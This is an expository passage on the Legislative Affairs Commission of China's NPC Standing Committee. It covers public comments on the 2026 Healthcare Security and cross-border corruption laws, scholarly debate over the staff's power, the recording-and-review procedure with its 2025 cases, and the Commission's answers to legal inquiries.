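The Healthcare Security Law went through the usual three readings. The second took place at the session of 27 to 30 April 2026, and the public could comment on the draft from 30 April to 29 May. The NPC's website received 343 submissions containing 1,845 comments, Huang told reporters in August. Fourteen NPC delegates sent another 39 comments through their own online platform, and ten letters arrived. Common requests included simpler payment for treatment away from home and rules on insurance for long-term care.

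The third draft, presented on 25 August, included both. It required local insurance agencies to settle bills from other regions directly, in full and on time. It also committed the state to setting up long-term care insurance, but left the details to the national healthcare security authority and other departments. According to Xinhua, some Standing Committee members and experts had also asked for rules on long-term care, so that addition cannot be credited to public comments alone.

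In the group discussion that afternoon, Guo Shuqing, a former banking regulator, said the law should first define "healthcare security". 法治日报 reported that Ouyang Changqiong agreed and wanted the definition in Article 2, partly to make clear how the law related to the existing Social Insurance Law. Another member, Li Huiqiong, asked for basic rules on who would qualify for long-term care insurance and how it would be funded.

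The Standing Committee passed the law on 28 August. Article 2 of the adopted text lists the activities that the law covers but does not define healthcare security. Under the same article, the Social Insurance Law and other rules apply where the law has no provision. According to 法治日报, the head of the Commission's Office for Administrative Law later explained that the law set firm rules for fairly mature reforms and only general principles for those still under way. That would also explain why the long-term care provision left so much to the government.

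The law against cross-border corruption moved faster. The National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption agency, submitted the bill, and its director, Liu Jinguo, introduced it on 25 August. The bill had 47 articles on investigations, international cooperation and the duties of companies that do business abroad. The NPC's website received 1,263 comments in 268 submissions. Eleven local outreach offices in the Legislative Affairs Commission's network sent more than 1,000 additional comments.

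People asked for a clearer statement of the law's aims, more detailed procedures for handling cases, and better protection for trade secrets, personal information and whistleblowers. On 30 October Huang announced the main changes in the second draft. It would require anti-corruption work to follow the Constitution and legal procedures and respect human rights, and would strengthen protection for secrets and personal data. Companies operating across borders would have to appoint compliance staff suited to their size, business and risks. Huang did not mention whistleblower protection among the main changes.

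The Standing Committee took up the second draft on 2 November and adopted the law on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), less than eleven weeks after the first reading.

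## How much power does the Commission have, and is it legitimate?

Standing Committee members voted on both of those laws, but the Commission's staff had sorted the comments and prepared the revisions. Scholars disagree about whether this makes the staff useful assistants or unelected lawmakers. Most of the debate is about bills, but the Commission's power is easier to test after a law has passed, when the Commission tells other state bodies to change their own rules and they can refuse.

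### The "invisible legislators"

In *Invisible Legislators*, Lu (2013) used that term for staff whom traditional theory does not count as legislators but who strongly influence, and sometimes dominate, the agenda, structure and content of laws. The term could also cover lawyers in government ministries, but Lu treated the legislative affairs commissions of national and local people's congresses as the clearest case. In Lu's account, the commissions exert influence mainly in legislative planning, drafting, the review of bills, and the interpretation of existing laws.

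The Commission's staff allocate limited places on the agenda when they rank projects for the legislative plans, and Lu thought these choices depended largely on the staff's own motives and values. During review, the staff control much of what members read about a bill and write the changes that the CLC adopts. Lu acknowledged that all legislatures need specialists, but the Chinese staff have unusual influence because the CLC relies on the Commission and some Commission leaders hold legislative seats.

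Lu objected mainly on democratic grounds, because assistants can end up controlling the people they are supposed to assist. Lu also worried that some staff lacked the necessary skills and that private interests might capture others, but still wanted to keep the staff. One proposed remedy was to make staff justify their recommendations. Another was to let outsiders submit arguments on a bill, much as a "friend of the court" does in a lawsuit, so that members would have information from someone other than the staff.

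According to Fan's summary, the scholar Chu Chenge argues that the Commission can filter out opinions that the Standing Committee's leaders dislike, and so impose their will, or its own, on the other members. Cai Dingjian had made a similar point in 2004, arguing that the small-group discussions let the Commission pick "arbitrarily" among members' opinions.

There is good evidence that the Commission could suppress opinions. It summarises the group discussions, no member can put an amendment to a vote, and members receive its digest of public comments but not the originals. Evidence that it does suppress them is much thinner. Proving it would require comparing the original comments with the internal briefs, and the Commission has released only a few briefs, all from the early years of online consultation. Fan suggests that it could filter public comments in the same way as members' opinions,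 but infers this from its control of the process.

A suggestion's absence from a law is only weak evidence of filtering. The Healthcare Security Law does not contain the definition that two members requested, but the CLC may have considered the idea and rejected it. The charge of filtering is also hard to reconcile with the view that staff are legislators in their own right. If staff remove opinions to please the leadership, they have power over ordinary members but use it on the leadership's behalf.

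### The case for the staff

The practical defence of the Commission's power is that the Standing Committee could not manage without the Commission's staff. Most Standing Committee members are part-time, and someone has to read the public comments on draft laws, which numbered 364,000 in 2025, according to Zhao's work report. This is a strong argument for having expert staff, but a weaker one for letting the same staff write the only summary that members see.

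Defenders can also point out that elected bodies keep the formal decisions, but Fan concludes that members are often "merely rubber-stamping" the staff's work. 钱, in a study of the Standing Committee's constitutional position, would also require more than a formal vote to justify its power to legislate. The Standing Committee is too small to claim, as the full NPC can, that it broadly represents the whole population, so 钱 bases its legitimacy on genuine discussion among members and openness to the public. 钱 warns that a legislature must not become a technical bureaucracy remote from democratic politics. The Standing Committee moves closer to that as the Commission's staff do more of the real weighing of opinions.

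Another reply is that the staff do not set the priorities. The Party leadership approves the five-year plan, and Guo Hui (2020), in *雙重立法者*, describes how Party organisations inside the NPC carry out instructions, refer questions upwards and mobilise members before votes. Chen (2015), in *Does the National People's Congress Matter?*, used interviews with political insiders and a case study of the Budget Law, and found that the NPC plays a significant role but has typically been under Party control. It is therefore hard to imagine the Commission pushing through a major law that the leadership opposed. But this reply does little to answer the democratic objection, since ordinary members have no more control when the leadership makes the decisions than when the staff do.

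The legal scholar Michael Dowdle takes the most favourable view. He wrote in 1997 that lobbyists were increasingly targeting the Commission, and he called it the first central government organ to openly acknowledge the value of pluralist politics. People who had lost an argument while a ministry was drafting a bill could try again with the Commission, which encouraged this. Commission employees told Fan's team in 2014 that they put substantial resources into hearing different sides, particularly through public consultation.

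Dowdle's observation is almost thirty years old, and the later support for it comes from interviews with the Commission's own staff. The Commission may also be open to lobbying without giving everyone an equal hearing. The claim that banks have particular influence over the plans rests on an interview with one former deputy director.

### Checking other bodies' rules

Through recording and review, the Commission checks rules made by other state bodies. The NPC Standing Committee's *Decision on Improving and Strengthening the System of Recording and Review* (2023) sets out the current procedure. It supplements the Legislation Law and the Council of Chairpersons' 2019 working measures.

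The process begins with filing. Within 30 days of publication, the State Council must file its administrative regulations, the National Commission of Supervision its supervisory regulations, and the country's highest court and prosecuting body their interpretations of the law. Local legislatures must file their regulations by the same deadline, including those for autonomous areas and special economic zones. The Standing Committee's General Office checks the paperwork and passes the documents to the Commission and the relevant special committees. Hong Kong and Macao also file their laws, which the Standing Committee reviews on narrower grounds under the two cities' basic laws.

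The Commission can open a review on its own initiative or take a referral from another body. Certain state organs, including the Supreme People's Court, can submit a "review request", which obliges the Commission and the special committees to conduct a review. Everyone else, including any citizen or company, can submit a "review suggestion". The Commission must study each suggestion, but it starts a formal review only if it finds a possible problem.

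Reviewers ask whether a rule complies with the Constitution, higher-ranking law and the proper procedures, and whether it takes away rights or adds duties without authority. They also consider whether its methods are proportionate to its aims and whether it follows major Party decisions. If the Commission thinks a rule needs to change, it proceeds as follows:

1. It contacts the body that made the rule. If that body agrees in writing to amend or repeal it by a set date, the Commission can suspend the review.
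2. If there is no such agreement, the Commission sends a written review opinion. The body has two months to explain in writing what it will do.
3. If the reply is late, the Commission can send a reminder or call in the officials responsible.
4. If the body still does not correct the rule, the Commission or a special committee can propose action by the Standing Committee. The Council of Chairpersons decides whether the proposal goes forward.
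5. The Standing Committee can order a correction, annul the rule or issue an interpretation of the law.

The Commission therefore cannot strike down a rule itself. The Standing Committee can, but according to Fan, it had never annulled one through this process by July 2025, so in practice the Commission's view has been final.

The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law slightly strengthened the Commission's position. The 2015 version had allowed it to send "research opinions" (研究意见) to other bodies, and the amendment replaced these with "review opinions" (审查意见). The opinions are still not legally binding, but Zhang Xiang (2024), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *论备案审查的效力* that dropping the word "research" makes them look more authoritative and more like a distinct stage in the procedure.

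### The cases in 2025

State bodies filed 2,309 documents in 2025, including 1,976 local regulations, according to the Commission's report for that year, which Shen Chunyao presented on 22 December. Zhao gave the total as 2,218 in the March 2026 work report, without explaining the difference. The Commission's number is probably safer to use because it comes with a full breakdown by type.

Both reports count 6,705 suggestions from citizens and organisations, a record according to Changhao Wei's *2025 Recording & Review Report*. No state organ submitted a review request that year, so all applications for review came from the public.

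In one successful challenge, citizens objected to Shanghai's rules for granting permanent local *hukou*, the household registration that ties a person to a place. People who move to the city can eventually apply for it, but the rules, updated in December 2024, excluded anyone with a criminal record. The Commission concluded that restrictions on people who have served a sentence must be necessary and limited in scope. It found that Shanghai's blanket exclusion had no basis in national law, conflicted with the constitutional principle of equality, and was inconsistent with the Party's 2024 call to seal the records of minor crimes.

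Wei reported that Shanghai repealed the requirement in November 2025. The city government had issued the requirement, and its documents are not filed with the Standing Committee, so the Commission worked with other supervisory bodies to have it changed.

The Commission also organises searches for defective rules, which reach far more rules than citizens' complaints do. After the Private Sector Promotion Law passed in April 2025, it organised a search for rules that conflicted with the law. The search identified 1,466 documents to amend or repeal, 1,371 of them issued by local governments. A separate search found 1,209 outdated local regulations, and the responsible legislatures had dealt with 947 of them by December.

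The Commission can also choose to leave a rule alone. Some places regulated new technologies, such as self-driving vehicles, before any national law clearly covered them. The Commission accepted these rules as necessary experiments, provided that local authorities adjust them once national law covers the technology.

### Why other bodies comply

Zhang compares the Commission's opinions with declarations of incompatibility in Britain. British courts can declare that a statute violates human rights but cannot strike it down. Parliament usually changes the law anyway, because ignoring the court would be politically damaging. Chinese bodies also tend to correct their rules after the Commission issues an opinion, often quickly. Zhang attributes this to the NPC's constitutional rank, strong political support for constitutional review and the use of Party policy as a standard. Negotiation also helps,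 since the parties can usually reach agreement.

In Britain, however, the pressure on the government comes from public opinion, while in China it comes mostly from above. The body that made the rule knows that the Standing Committee could annul it, and correcting the rule voluntarily is less embarrassing than making the Standing Committee act.

Some opinions have had effects well beyond the rule under review. In 2017 the Commission rejected local laws that made the final payment for government-funded construction depend on official audits. Courts later relied on that opinion in several contract disputes, according to an empirical study that Fan describes.

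But compliance is not automatic. In 2020 the Commission found that a levy for civil aviation lacked the legal basis that the Budget Law requires, and raised the matter with the Ministry of Justice. Four years later, Zhang found no sign of a correction or of any proposal for the Standing Committee to intervene. Delays also occur in ordinary cases. Of eleven rules left uncorrected after the Commission's 2024 report, three were still awaiting correction in December 2025. Outsiders know about most cases only from these annual reports, which describe only some cases, so they cannot calculate a reliable compliance rate.

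A bigger problem is that correcting a rule in one place does not necessarily change similar rules elsewhere. In 2020 the Commission objected to rules in five cities that required taxi drivers to have a local hukou or residence permit. All five dropped the requirement, but other cities kept theirs. Scholars challenged such rules in nine more cities in 2022, and the Commission was still finding them in 2023.

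The 2023 decision was meant to solve this by requiring other bodies to fix the same problem once a rule has been "corrected or annulled". Zhang thinks the wording leaves unclear whether this requirement applies when a body changes its rule after hearing from the Commission, which is how corrections normally happen. Zhang argues that it should, and that the Commission should publish all its opinions with reasons so that other bodies know what to change.

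A dedicated law on recording and review could settle the question. In its 2026 legislative plan, the Standing Committee promises to study such a law in depth and to act against late or incomplete corrections. The law is not on the plan's list of preparatory projects, so a bill is unlikely to appear soon. Lin Yan's *备案审查的制度变迁及其原因* (2024) recommends a more workable annulment procedure and better-reasoned opinions.

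The Commission would probably write much of such a law itself. It was the principal drafter of the 2023 decision, which the Standing Committee passed after a single round of deliberation, according to NPC Observer's page on the decision. Chu had already accused the Commission of using its control over the 2015 amendment to the Legislation Law to expand its powers.

### Answers to legal inquiries

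The Commission has much less power when it answers legal inquiries (法律询问). Provincial legislatures and central government bodies can ask it how the law applies to a particular situation. The Commission has answered such inquiries since at least the 1980s. According to a staff member, it had given more than 2,000 answers by 2014, but only a fraction are public.

In 2003 a court in Hunan hearing an administrative lawsuit asked a local branch of China Mobile for a party's call log. The company refused, citing Article 40 of the Constitution, which protects the freedom and privacy of correspondence. Under that article, only the police and prosecutors may examine correspondence, and only for criminal investigations or national security. The Hunan authorities asked the Commission, which said that a call log was protected correspondence and that the court could not have it.

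Fan reports that Chinese courts have nevertheless repeatedly used their evidence-gathering powers to obtain call logs and even text messages. Courts face no consequences for ignoring such an answer from the Commission. A review opinion, by contrast, goes to the body responsible for a rule, starts a two-month deadline and can lead to action by the Standing Committee. Still, the bodies that ask for an answer tend to follow it, and ministries have sometimes made an answer binding by writing it into their own rules.

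Some scholars object to the practice because only the Standing Committee has the power to interpret laws and the Constitution. The Hunan answer in effect interpreted the Constitution, which the Standing Committee itself has never formally done. The Commission agrees that its answers are not binding, but calls them "authoritative" because it helps write the laws. Chao Yongle (2023), in *法律询问答复的类型与适用控制*, defends the answers as advice, distinct from the Standing Committee's final interpretations, and would rather have clearer rules on their scope and procedure than end the practice. The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law left the provision unchanged.

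An answer from the Commission can still acquire legal force if another body adopts it. In 2024 the Hong Kong government asked the Commission about the city's planned national security legislation. The Commission suggested a definition of "Central Authorities", which Hong Kong included in its Safeguarding National Security Ordinance.
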